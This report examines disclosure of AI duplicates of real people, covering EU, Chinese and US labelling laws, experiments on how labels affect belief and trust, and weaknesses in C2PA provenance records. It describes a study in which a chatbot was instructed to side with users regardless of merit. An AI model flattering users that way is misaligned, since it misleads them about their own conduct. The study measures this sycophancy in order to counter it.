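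It is harder to inform people who see only a clip than people who start watching late. Suppose a broadcaster publishes a labelled interview with a politician's duplicate, and a viewer cuts out twenty seconds and posts them. If the label was part of the picture throughout, it will still be in the clip unless the viewer crops it out. If it was only in the opening titles or the website's video player, the clip will look like a real interview.

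The viewer has not used AI to make anything, so is probably not a deployer, and neither is a platform that only hosts the clip. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve labels, but Article 50 does not oblige them to. The broadcaster can reduce the risk of losing its label by embedding it in the picture, which the code favours. A hidden mark may also survive the cut, depending on the technique.

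A label can mislead if it stays on a clip cut from a longer interview. If it reads "approved by the senator", viewers will assume that she approved the clip, when she approved only the full interview. Cutting the second half of an answer can reverse its meaning. A safer label identifies what she approved, such as an interview published on a certain date, so that viewers can look for the original.

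The next case is a mourner who knows she is talking to a duplicate but forgets. A daughter reads the notice when she opens a griefbot of her father, and after an hour she is writing to it as if he were there. She still knows that it is a griefbot and would say so if somebody asked her, but she is no longer thinking about it.

The Commission thinks a single prominent notice is likely to be enough for most AI systems. In riskier settings, including AI companions to which people may become attached, it thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary, but it does not say how often. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a reminder at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, which would be too late for the daughter, who lost track after one hour.

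The Commission also expects a system to disclose what it is whenever someone asks or seems confused about it. If the daughter asks "Dad, is that really you?", the griefbot cannot stay in character and answer yes. A less direct question, such as "Are you proud of me?", is harder to handle. She may know that a machine will answer and want to hear the answer anyway, in which case a reminder only interrupts her, or she may have begun to treat the answer as her father's. The provider has to infer which from the conversation, and will sometimes be wrong.

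In the last case, a colleague receives a message from someone's duplicate. In *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Sadat Shirvani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 social media users about eight imagined uses of such duplicates. In one, the duplicate adjusts the tone of the user's draft replies. In another, it talks to the user's contacts by itself. In a third, called "Undercover Rejection", it turns down invitations that the user would feel uncomfortable declining. Participants saw the convenience, but the study also found that duplicates could make people online more sceptical of one another. Undercover Rejection would presumably lose most of its appeal if each message began with a notice that an AI had written it.

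Under the Commission's reading, if a person has properly reviewed the message and sent it, the colleague is dealing with that person, and the provider has no duty to disclose the AI's help. If the duplicate sends the message itself, it must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting, even if a human could have stepped in.

The second and third parts of a full disclosure are whom the duplicate imitates and whether that person approved. The guidelines come closest to covering these with the requirement to name a principal, but it leaves gaps. A message headed "AI agent acting for Maya" shows that Maya has delegated something, but not whether she has seen the message or will keep a deadline the agent accepts. If a fraudster makes a duplicate of Maya, it imitates her but acts for the fraudster, so an honest notice would have to name both of them, and the fraudster won't provide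 one.

### China and California

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require visible or audible labels on several kinds of synthetic content, including cloned voices, generated faces and text from systems that simulate a person in conversation. Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Both requirements apply even if the person represented has consented.

The Chinese rules cover more of the distribution chain than Article 50 does. People who post synthetic content must declare it, with no general exemption for personal use, and platforms must check files for hidden labels and warn users about content that is or may be synthetic. But a provider may supply a file without a visible label if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

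California's AI Transparency Act, operative in part since 2 August 2026, lets users decide whether to add a visible label. According to a staff analysis for the California Legislature, the companies it covers must give users that option and offer a free tool for checking whether the company's system made or altered a piece of content. The act, as passed in 2024, applies to providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not in text.

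An actor's authorised duplicate in a Californian video would therefore carry a hidden disclosure if its maker used one of the covered systems, but the act would not require a visible one. A viewer who suspected that the video was AI-generated could upload it to a company's detection tool, but would first have to guess which company's system had made it.

### The gap in the advertising laws

New York and California have passed laws that require visible disclosure in advertising, but the laws cover invented people. New York's law took effect on 9 June 2026. *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that advertisers must conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" or pay $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law exempts audio advertisements and those that use AI only to translate.

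Under the statute's full definition, a synthetic performer must not be recognisable to viewers as any identifiable real person, so duplicates are excluded. Huamani quotes a shorter definition, digital media "that appear as a real person", which seems to include them. This law requires advertisers to label a performer they have invented, but not a duplicate of a famous actress used with her permission.

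The result is odd because the duplicate of the actress is probably more likely to mislead. Viewers have no opinion of the invented woman, but they may trust the actress and believe she spoke the words or used the toothpaste.

The law's history helps explain the gap. Its biggest supporter was the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members stand to lose work to invented performers. An advertiser who copies a recognisable actor needs her permission under laws on the use of her likeness, but once she agrees, those laws don't require the advertiser to tell the audience.

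California's law, SB 1050, which was signed in September 2026 and cannot take effect before January 2027, has the same gap. An advertisement that "prominently includes" a synthetic performer needs a clear and conspicuous disclosure, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 1050* (2026). The bill as introduced defined a synthetic performer as one not intended to depict a specific real person, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation End of Session Check-In* describes the signed version in similar terms. A publisher or broadcaster has to stop running an unlabelled advertisement only after receiving a court order.

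Greenspoon Marder's *New York Started It, California Looks to Be Next* reports that an advertiser could comply by using the phrase "no human performer is depicted". That is accurate for the invented woman but would be false for a duplicate of the actress, because the advertisement depicts her.

Another Californian bill would have covered part of the gap. LegiScan's *CA SB1146* (2026) lists its subject as digital replicas and synthetic performers in advertisements for health products and services. A committee held the bill back in August 2026. The bill used two separate terms, which suggests that its drafters did not think "synthetic performer" included copies of real people.

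Other rules, including general laws against misleading claims, may still apply to particular advertisements. The law firm Wiley's *Is This Real?* (2026) lists separate statutes on election messages in New York, New Hampshire and New Jersey. For an ordinary toothpaste advertisement with an authorised duplicate, the advertiser's duty depends on where the advertisement runs. If the New York advertiser also showed it in France, the duplicate would need a label there, because the European Commission applies Article 50 to foreign companies that show deepfakes of celebrities to audiences in the EU.

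## What labels do to belief and trust

Suppose the toothpaste advertiser does label its duplicate of the actress, and a viewer reads the label. The viewer now knows that the video is synthetic. She may also stop believing what it shows, for example that the actress uses this toothpaste. She may be less inclined to buy it, and she may trust the actress or the advertiser less.

A label can affect whether people know that an item is synthetic, whether they believe its content, whether it persuades them and whether they trust the speaker. It may change one of these without changing the others, and that isn't always a failure. For example, if an advertisement uses an AI duplicate of an actress but gives sound reasons for buying a toothpaste, a viewer who knows she never spoke the words can still reasonably act on those reasons.

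Nearly all the experiments use deceptive clips, misleading pictures or text with no named speaker, so their results apply only partly to a duplicate that a museum or an employer openly presents as a duplicate.

### Knowing that something is synthetic

A warning that doesn't identify the synthetic item is of little use. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed people in Britain five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. Without a warning, 32.9% of viewers who saw a good deepfake among the five noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only genuine videos. The researchers told another group that at least one of the videos was fake. Only 21.6% of this group picked out the deepfake and nothing else, barely more than the 20% expected from choosing one video at random. Nearly half picked more than one video,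 so the warning may have mainly made people suspicious of the genuine ones.

A label on the item itself does this much better. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports that 94.6% of readers who were told an AI had written a political message believed that claim.

With video, people also check for themselves. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, warned 34 people that the video they were about to watch was a deepfake, and 28 of them afterwards agreed that it was. When explaining why, 20 of the 28 pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect, and only 12 mentioned the warning. They seem to have treated the warning as a prompt to look for faults. If so, labels may become less convincing as duplicates improve, because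 people will find fewer faults.

### Believing what it shows

If a viewer knows that a confession is fake, it should no longer count as evidence of guilt. Clark and Lewandowsky tested whether people actually discount it. Their experiment had 275 American participants in seven groups, one of which was the 34 people above. All of them read about John Carter, a fictional local official, and then watched a one-minute video of him admitting that he took a bribe, apparently filmed in secret in a bar.

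Some groups saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with another man's face swapped in. A control group saw the real recording with the noise of a slot machine covering the incriminating words. Before the video, some groups read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and some read a specific warning that this video was one. Everyone then answered two questions on a scale from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The average answers were:

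| Video | Warning | Is he guilty of a crime? | Is the video a deepfake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake | General | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 1.88 |
| Real | None | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| Real | General | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Real | Specific (and false) | 1.29 | 0.97 |
| Control | None | −0.29 | 0.00 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points, from −0.29 in the control group to 2.14. With the specific warning, the rating was still 0.91 points above the control group's, so about 37% of the video's effect (0.91 ÷ 2.43) remained.

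That figure is imprecise because each group had only 34 to 48 people. Even if we treat the effect without a warning as exact, the share that survives a warning could plausibly be between about 9% and 66%. But the paper's two other experiments also suggest that some of the effect survives. In the first, with 175 people, those who had read the specific warning gave Carter an average guilt rating of 0.87, against −0.40 in the control group. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confesses to having been seen eating meat. People who had read that her video was a deepfake still leaned towards believing the confession, with an average rating of 1.04, compared with 2.00 for people who saw the real video without a warning.

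Some of this may be reasonable, since a viewer who thinks the warning has a one-in-four chance of being wrong has some reason to suspect Carter. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore looked separately at people who accepted that the video was fake. In the first experiment, these 52 people gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, the same as the whole warned group, and 28 of them relied on the video's content to conclude that he was guilty. However, the 52 seem to include people who answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was a deepfake, so doubts about the warning could still explain part of the effect.

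The fictional setting is another difficulty. Carter doesn't exist, so participants had to imagine a world in which he does and then treat the video as false within that world. Clark and Lewandowsky call this a "nested fiction" and accept that some participants may have lost track of it, although nothing in the participants' written explanations suggested this. Some participants may also have judged Carter guilty in the way film audiences judge a character guilty, without believing that what they saw was real.

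*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), published in August, reports two much larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake of a woman who claimed to have seen a local politician driving the car. A warning that the video was probably a deepfake and its content probably false lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but they stayed well above those of people who saw no video.

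The warning had more effect on whether people thought the video was a deepfake than on how guilty they thought the politician was. In the first experiment, it accounted for about 27% of the variation in deepfake judgments and about 13% of the variation in guilt judgments. In the second, the figures were about 18% and 6%.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that a warning leaves a gap in the story, because a person who rejects the accusation about who was driving the car has no other suspect. If they are right, a label might work better with a replacement for the false content, such as a link to what the real person said, but they did not test this.

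In their second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The warning reduced the guilt ratings more when she was introduced as a doctor. This is mildly encouraging, since duplicates of trusted people can presumably do the most damage. But even the warning and the fraud convictions together removed only about half of the effect that the doctor's accusation had without a warning.

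A label's wording also affects how much it lowers belief. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed each of 7,579 Americans a social media post with a misleading AI-generated picture. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. If belief follows a normal curve, the first label would move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile to about the 44th, and the second to about the 39th. In the second experiment, a label stating that the picture was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

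These results make it hard for the deployer of an honest duplicate to choose a label. "AI-generated" is accurate but had the weakest effect on belief in the first experiment. "Manipulated" had a stronger effect, but on a museum's authorised duplicate it would wrongly suggest that someone had tampered with a recording. The museum may not need the stronger effect, though. Disclosure is meant to tell people how something was made, and participants found "AI-generated" the most helpful label for understanding this about a picture.

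The same label did not significantly change how willing people were to share, like or comment on a post. Some participants said they had missed the label at first, even though each saw only one post, so more people would probably miss it in a busy feed.

### Being persuaded

Gallegos and colleagues ran their experiment in July 2024 with 1,601 Americans. A language model wrote four messages in favour of policies that few people have firm views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each participant read one message, which was either labelled as written by an expert AI model, labelled as written by a human policy expert, or not labelled.

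The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. Compared with no label, the AI label changed support by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so an effect of more than two points in either direction, about a fifth of the messages' effect, is unlikely. About 92% of the people who saw a label believed it, so disbelief cannot explain the lack of a significant difference.

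There were some hints of a preference for human authors. Among people who did not doubt the labels, the message was 1.82 points less persuasive with the AI label than with the human one, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Older people responded significantly less to the AI label than to the human one. The AI label was also rather flattering, since it described the model as an expert.

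The messages relied on evidence, and the researchers had corrected any factual errors. A good argument doesn't become worse when the reader learns that a machine wrote it, so this result isn't simply a failure of labelling.

But duplicates also give testimony. Suppose a duplicate of a retired judge gives reasons for changing the bail laws. A listener can assess those reasons regardless of who came up with them. The duplicate then adds that in thirty years on the bench she never saw the present system work. The listener has only the judge's word for this, and the judge may never have said it. A good label would make the testimony less persuasive without changing the force of the argument. Gallegos and colleagues tested arguments from an unnamed expert, so we can infer little from their result about how people would treat a labelled duplicate's memories.

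Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested labels in live conversation, which is closer to how people use a duplicate. Each of 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict in their life. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the participant's side. For some participants, a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" stayed above the chat throughout. It had no detectable effect on what they thought of the chatbot or of their own behaviour.

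Two stronger banners warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one of these added that this could harm their relationships. Both banners slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their inclination to return to it, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. But people remained just as convinced they had been in the right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends.

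The plain banner may have failed because most people who use a chatbot in a study probably already assume that it is an AI. An employee who gets a message in her manager's style may not. The stronger banners gave users new information but still did not change their judgements of themselves. They also did not change how far users felt understood and cared for. This could matter for griefbots, because a mourner may return to one mainly for that feeling, and nothing in the experiment suggests that a banner would weaken it.

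### Trusting the speaker

When a duplicate speaks, the audience may come to distrust the represented person, the system or whoever deployed it. A label can affect trust in each of them differently.

An AI duplicate may harm the person it represents even if nobody is fooled. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a week-long experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the people who had stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch one, the moderate politician Sybrand Buma gave an extreme speech against immigration.

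Viewers found these clips much less believable than real ones but thought worse of the politicians anyway. The damage was greatest among people who had supported the politicians. A fact-check shown afterward further reduced belief in the video but did not repair the politician's reputation. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week.

This study tested fact-checks that people read only after watching the video, rather than labels. Clark and Lewandowsky found a similar effect when the warning came first. People who had read that Carter's confession was a deepfake still rated him less suitable for public office than the control group did. If a museum's duplicate of a painter said something offensive, a label might not protect her reputation either. A notice that she had approved the duplicate could harm it further, because visitors might think she stood by the remark.

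People who disclose their use of AI may also lose others' trust. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, cite 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations that disclosed using AI were trusted less than those that did not, apparently because others saw their work as less legitimate. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, adds that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

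This loss of trust gives deployers a reason not to disclose. A manager who labels her duplicate's messages loses some trust for certain, while one who conceals the duplicate loses it only if someone finds out. A legal duty to disclose makes concealment riskier, but Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that managers who disclose would still lose trust.

The loss of trust is sometimes fair. If a student learns that her teacher's duplicate wrote the comments on her essay, she has found out something about how much attention the teacher gave it. She would have less reason to lose trust in him if he had written the comments himself and only used a synthetic voice to read them aloud. A label that reads only "AI" doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

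Akpinar and colleagues found signs that this distinction matters to readers. They asked 69 people, most of them with advanced degrees, to judge summaries of machine-learning papers. Summaries written by a human and edited by a language model got better ratings than those written entirely by either. The readers could not reliably tell which summaries involved AI, but their beliefs about AI involvement affected their ratings. A human author can therefore get lower ratings if readers wrongly believe the author used AI.

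LeeYouk tested a more detailed kind of disclosure in a social media feed where creators could record which parts of a picture AI had made and why. In an early interview, one creator admitted to not disclosing small AI edits for fear that viewers would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. LeeYouk then tested the finished system with 15 creators and 15 viewers. The creators thought it helped them explain their choices, and the viewers became more aware of partial edits. But viewers who approved of a disclosure did not consistently trust the picture with it. That seems right, because a creator can fully and honestly disclose how they made a picture of something that never happened.

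### Wrong labels and missing labels

In the table above, a false warning on the real recording of Carter was associated with a fall in his guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.29. Measured against the control group, the false warning removed about 36% of a genuine confession's effect. In the vegan influencer experiment, the corresponding fall from 2.00 to 1.56 was not statistically significant, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

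A guilty person could dismiss a genuine recording as fake, and researchers call the advantage gained this way the "liar's dividend". A politician with an authorised duplicate would have an especially convenient excuse, because people would know that a system capable of producing the recording existed.

False labels could also be common. Suppose 5% of the videos on a platform are synthetic, and its software labels 80% of these but also 5% of the real ones. In every 1,000 videos, the software would label 40 synthetic ones and about 48 real ones, so more than half of the labels would be wrong. Lewis and colleagues use a simple model of a viewer's beliefs to show that imperfect warnings help people recognise fakes but make them worse at recognising genuine videos, so overall accuracy can rise or fall.

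The general warning in the table did not make people more likely to think that the deepfake was fake, yet it lowered the guilt rating about as much as the specific warning did. It also lowered the rating for the real recording. People apparently became more cautious about video in general. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings for this reason. In the experiments by Spearing and colleagues, even a specific warning led people to consider the voiceover about the witness less reliable as well.

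Labels can also affect items that don't carry them. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 social media posts each. Half the posts had AI-generated pictures and half made true claims, in every combination. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw a label on every AI-generated picture, and a third saw some labels on the wrong pictures.

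People used the labels as clues to whether the claims were true. They rejected false claims with AI-generated pictures slightly more often when the pictures were labelled (84.9%) than when they were not (82.1%). But they also became more likely to reject true claims with AI-generated pictures and to accept false claims with human-made ones. They seem to have taken the lack of a label as a sign that a claim was true, though it was never meant as one.

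To see whether people's judgement had improved overall, the researchers calculated a measure called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

Sensitivity, or d′, is z(H) − z(FA), where H is the share of true claims that a person accepts, FA is the share of false claims she accepts, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepts false claims as readily as true ones has a d′ of 0. The labels didn't make people better at telling true claims from false ones. Average sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a small difference that only just reached statistical significance.

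This suggests that labels may lead people to trust labelled duplicates too little and unlabelled recordings too much. A visitor may disbelieve a labelled duplicate of a painter even when it accurately repeats something from her letters, then put too much faith in an unlabelled recording of her, which could be an undetected fake or a genuine recording in which she was lying.

A label can also be designed to reassure people. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (May 2026), Erscoi and Kinnunen asked 47 Americans to listen to 20 clips each and mark any passages that sounded artificial. Some clips were genuine, some synthetic and some a mixture. On a random half of the trials, listeners also saw the words "This originates from a verified source", regardless of whether the clip was genuine.

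The label had no reliable overall effect on how well people detected synthetic speech or how they rated the quality of the voice. People marked about 3 percentage points less of the synthetic speech when the label was present, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 7-point fall to a 1-point rise. They also spent about half a minute less on clips with the label.

This is weak evidence that false reassurance is harmless. The listeners knew they were looking for synthetic speech, and Erscoi and Kinnunen think this probably weakened the label's effect. In fully synthetic clips, people marked only 8.3% of the speech as artificial, so a label could not have made their detection much worse. The study also didn't measure whether listeners trusted the speaker or would have acted on the message. An unsuspecting customer who hears a familiar voice on the phone might rely much more on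 the word "verified."

Labels may influence how people look at a face. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people as they viewed real and synthetic faces with correct labels, wrong labels or none. A brain response associated with reassessing what one sees was stronger for faces with wrong labels than for unlabelled ones. But the researchers had chosen synthetic faces that most people recognise as synthetic, so the participants may simply have noticed that some labels were wrong. The recordings don't show whether anyone believed or trusted the faces less.

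### Openly labelled duplicates

Few experiments have tested duplicates that disclose they are AI. The closest is a field experiment at a company, where employees read answers from their chief executive and from an AI trained on the executive's past messages. They correctly identified the AI's answers 59% of the time. They found answers less helpful when they believed the AI had written them, whoever the author was. An employee might have decided that an answer came from the AI because it was unhelpful, so this result alone doesn't show what a label would do.

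*Why AI Boss Clones Might Never Catch On at Work* (2026) reports that interviews with 23 managers and workers revealed worries about lost trust and authenticity. However, people may react to a duplicate differently than they expect.

Another experiment suggests that people may check work less carefully when a label makes the AI sound like a person. Researchers gave 1,261 managers identical documents containing errors and attributed them to an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human. Among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational charts, those reviewing documents attributed to an AI employee caught 16% fewer errors than those reviewing documents attributed to an AI tool. A duplicate's label goes further, because it names a particular colleague. "AI version of Maya" might lead people to check a document less carefully than "AI-generated" would, even though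 it discloses more. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Trust may also depend on whether the real person uses the same channel as the duplicate. Mitrevska and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans. Readers trusted a profile less when they thought an AI had written it, but only if they believed the set mixed human and AI profiles. By analogy, an executive who answers some messages herself and leaves the rest to her duplicate might lose more trust than one whose duplicate answers everything. The analogy is loose because the Airbnb readers had no existing relationship with the hosts.

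There seems to be no experiment that varies the label on a teacher's duplicate and measures what students learn, believe or think of the teacher. A label that made students distrust the duplicate a little would be useful if they then checked its answers, but harmful if they ignored correct explanations.

There is even less evidence on griefbots. Comparing labelled and unlabelled griefbots would be difficult and unethical, because researchers would have to hide from mourners that they were talking to a machine. Comparing different labels or different intervals between reminders would be easier to justify. Such a study would need to last for weeks, because earlier research cited by Wittenberg and colleagues suggests that labels lose some of their effect with repetition. Without such a study, regulators who require a reminder every three hours, or at any other interval, can only guess whether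 that interval works.

These experiments also don't test a notice that the represented person has approved the duplicate. A museum could test one by randomly varying whether the label on its duplicate of the painter names her and mentions her approval. Some of the duplicate's answers would come from her letters and interviews, and others would be extrapolated. The best label would make visitors more doubtful of the extrapolated answers without making them doubt the rest. The notice of approval might well make visitors trust every answer more, including the extrapolated ones, because she approved the duplicate.

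## Signed records of where a recording came from

Anyone can add a label to a video or crop one out, and viewers usually can't check who added a label. A provenance record, which describes a file's history, is harder to fake because it is signed. Software should be able to detect later changes to the record.

The leading standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It calls the records Content Credentials.

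### How a record works

Suppose a broadcaster interviews an authorised duplicate of a senator and exports the video with a signed record of its origin. A C2PA white paper (2025) divides such a record into three parts. The assertions are statements about the file, such as that a generative model created it. The claim gathers the assertions and links them to the signer. The claim signature makes later changes detectable.

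Every record needs at least two assertions. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited". The other ties the record to the file with a hash, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, and it is practically impossible to make a different file with the same one. If x is the protected content of the file and H is the hash function, the record stores

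h = H(x)

The exporting software also hashes the assertions and puts those hashes into the claim, C. It then signs the claim with a private key, k:

s = Sign(k, C)

This signature covers both the assertions and the video, because C depends on the assertions and one of them contains h. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but making one requires the private key.

A public key doesn't identify its owner, so the record includes a certificate in which a certificate authority confirms who owns the key. Browsers use the same kind of certificate to check websites. C2PA publishes a list of the authorities it trusts. The key normally belongs to the software or camera that made the record, so the certificate identifies a product or company, not the person using it.

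*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft, describes how a viewer's software then checks the file. The software looks for a signed record in the file, then checks the signature and whether the signer has a valid certificate on a trust list. Finally, it calculates the hash of the received file and compares it with h.

### What a valid signature shows

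A valid signature shows that someone with the signer's key signed these statements about this file, and that neither the statements nor the protected part of the file has changed since.

A valid signature does not show that the content is true, as C2PA states in its guide to the standard. If the senator's duplicate wrongly announced that a bridge had collapsed, the record would still be valid. The signature also does not show that the senator agreed to the interview, because a record can describe the tools accurately even if nobody asked her.

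It also doesn't show that the signer declared everything relevant. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that the standard doesn't require signers to disclose that they used generative AI.

A missing record shows even less about where a recording came from. OpenAI offers a free tool that checks for records and hidden marks from its own products. When the tool finds neither, OpenAI treats the result as inconclusive, because someone may have removed them.

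Signed records also have to reach people in a file. The New Hampshire voters who heard President Biden's cloned voice received only a phone call, so they could not have inspected a record even if the original audio had one. Young and colleagues note that the standard works for text only in formats that can hold the data, such as PDFs, so a duplicate's chat messages will usually have no record.

### Following one interview

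C2PA recommends making a record at significant events, such as a file's creation or export. The broadcaster's record is complete at first, with a statement that a generative model made the video, the name of the software and the hash of the full ten-minute file.

A viewer then trims the interview to twenty seconds. If her editing program supports the standard, it makes a new record for the clip, which lists the original as a "parent ingredient" and includes the original's record. People who receive the clip can't recalculate the original's hash from it because the rest of the interview is missing, so they have to rely on the check that the editing program made and noted in the new record. They may learn that somebody edited the interview, but not that cutting half of an answer reversed its meaning.

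If the program doesn't support the standard, it may drop the record or leave it attached to a clip that no longer matches the hash. The news site Indicator found that cropping an AI-generated video, or saving it to a laptop before uploading it, removed the data that many platforms rely on. In a test by The Decoder, a video from OpenAI's Sora kept its record when downloaded with the app's own button but lost it when saved with a right-click.

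Suppose the record survives the trim and the viewer uploads the clip. The platform compresses it, which changes the hash even if the picture looks the same. The platform could read the record first, label the post and attach a new record that refers to the old one. If it only adds the label, people will know the clip is synthetic but won't be able to inspect the evidence.

Next, someone plays the post and records the screen. The new file has the sound and picture but none of the attached data. A visible label may remain unless they crop it out. If they film the screen with a camera that signs its recordings, the new file could get a valid record showing that it came from a camera. That record would be accurate, but people might conclude that the camera had filmed the senator rather than a screen.

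When they repost the screen recording, the next platform has no information about AI to display. A hidden mark in the sound or picture may have survived, and software could use it to find a stored copy of the broadcaster's record. Young and colleagues would treat that result as low-confidence because the reposted clip doesn't match the stored hash. A journalist could still use the record to find the full interview.

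### Do platforms keep and show the records?

*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (The Washington Post, October 2025) describes a test in which the newspaper generated a video with Sora, confirmed that it had a record naming OpenAI, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube added any disclosure, placing the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to see.

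In a larger test the same year, Indicator published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped develop the standard, told Indicator that platforms sometimes read the records for internal purposes without showing them to users.

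In 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved. The result depended partly on the device that uploaded the file.

In the most recent audit, *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files had a machine-readable sign of AI origin. On 21 September they uploaded the files to four platforms, and a day later 36 of the 59 uploads had a label: 14 of 17 on Instagram, 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X and 5 of 8 on YouTube.

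Instagram's rate was 14% in one audit and 82% in the other. Instagram may have improved, but the audits used different tools and the later one was small, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of its usual performance.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts where they could. Most of the original signs of AI had gone, except for hidden marks that Google's and OpenAI's checkers could still detect. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added a record of its own label to the files. If a user downloads a labelled clip from TikTok and posts it elsewhere, the next platform could read that record. TikTok had joined C2PA's steering committee in July, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

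Platforms do worse with posts by ordinary users. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected posts with keywords such as "flood" and "war", examined 400 of them by hand and found 43 deepfakes, of which platforms had labelled only 14. They used the EU's broad definition of a deepfake, so not all of the 43 imitated a particular person. They also counted only posts with clear signs of generation or manipulation, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes.

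These audits mostly measure labels, which a platform can apply without keeping the provenance record. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to keep provenance data where technically feasible, and to let users inspect it. If platforms comply, a viewer who doubts a label on the senator's interview will be able to see what the label was based on.

### Weaknesses in the standard

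Even a record that reaches the viewer may be unreliable. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the C2PA standard and several tools that implement it. It finds that the standard's only security claims are that software can detect changes to the record and to the protected part of the file.

Golaszewski and colleagues argue that a trustworthy system needs to meet three more goals. The device that signs a file and the software that checks it should use the same time of signing. Approved checkers should give the same result on whether a record is valid. And software should detect a change to any part of the file. They conclude that the standard and its implementations currently achieve none of the five goals.

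The most serious problem is stolen or misused keys. A certificate authority can revoke a certificate, but the standard makes checking for revocation optional to protect privacy. Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. When Golaszewski and colleagues later tested the image, one approved checker reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

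Dates are vulnerable as well. An independent service can timestamp a signature, but the signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it. If the senator changed her mind about a subject, someone could presumably use this to make an old interview with her duplicate look recent.

The standard also lets signers leave parts of a file unprotected, for example so they can later remove a location for privacy. The researchers changed the location in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and an approved checker displayed the false location.

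Records can also fail without an attack. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Certificates expire, so a museum that wants its records to last will need to use C2PA's remedy, which is to add a trusted timestamp before the certificate expires.

None of these findings breaks the underlying cryptography, and most of the weaknesses look fixable. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard include some of the researchers' suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, did not address their remaining concerns. The researchers advise against relying on the standard yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. That seems right for courts, where someone may have a strong motive to forge a record. On social media, viewers are more likely to find no record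 than a forged one.

### Valid but misleading records

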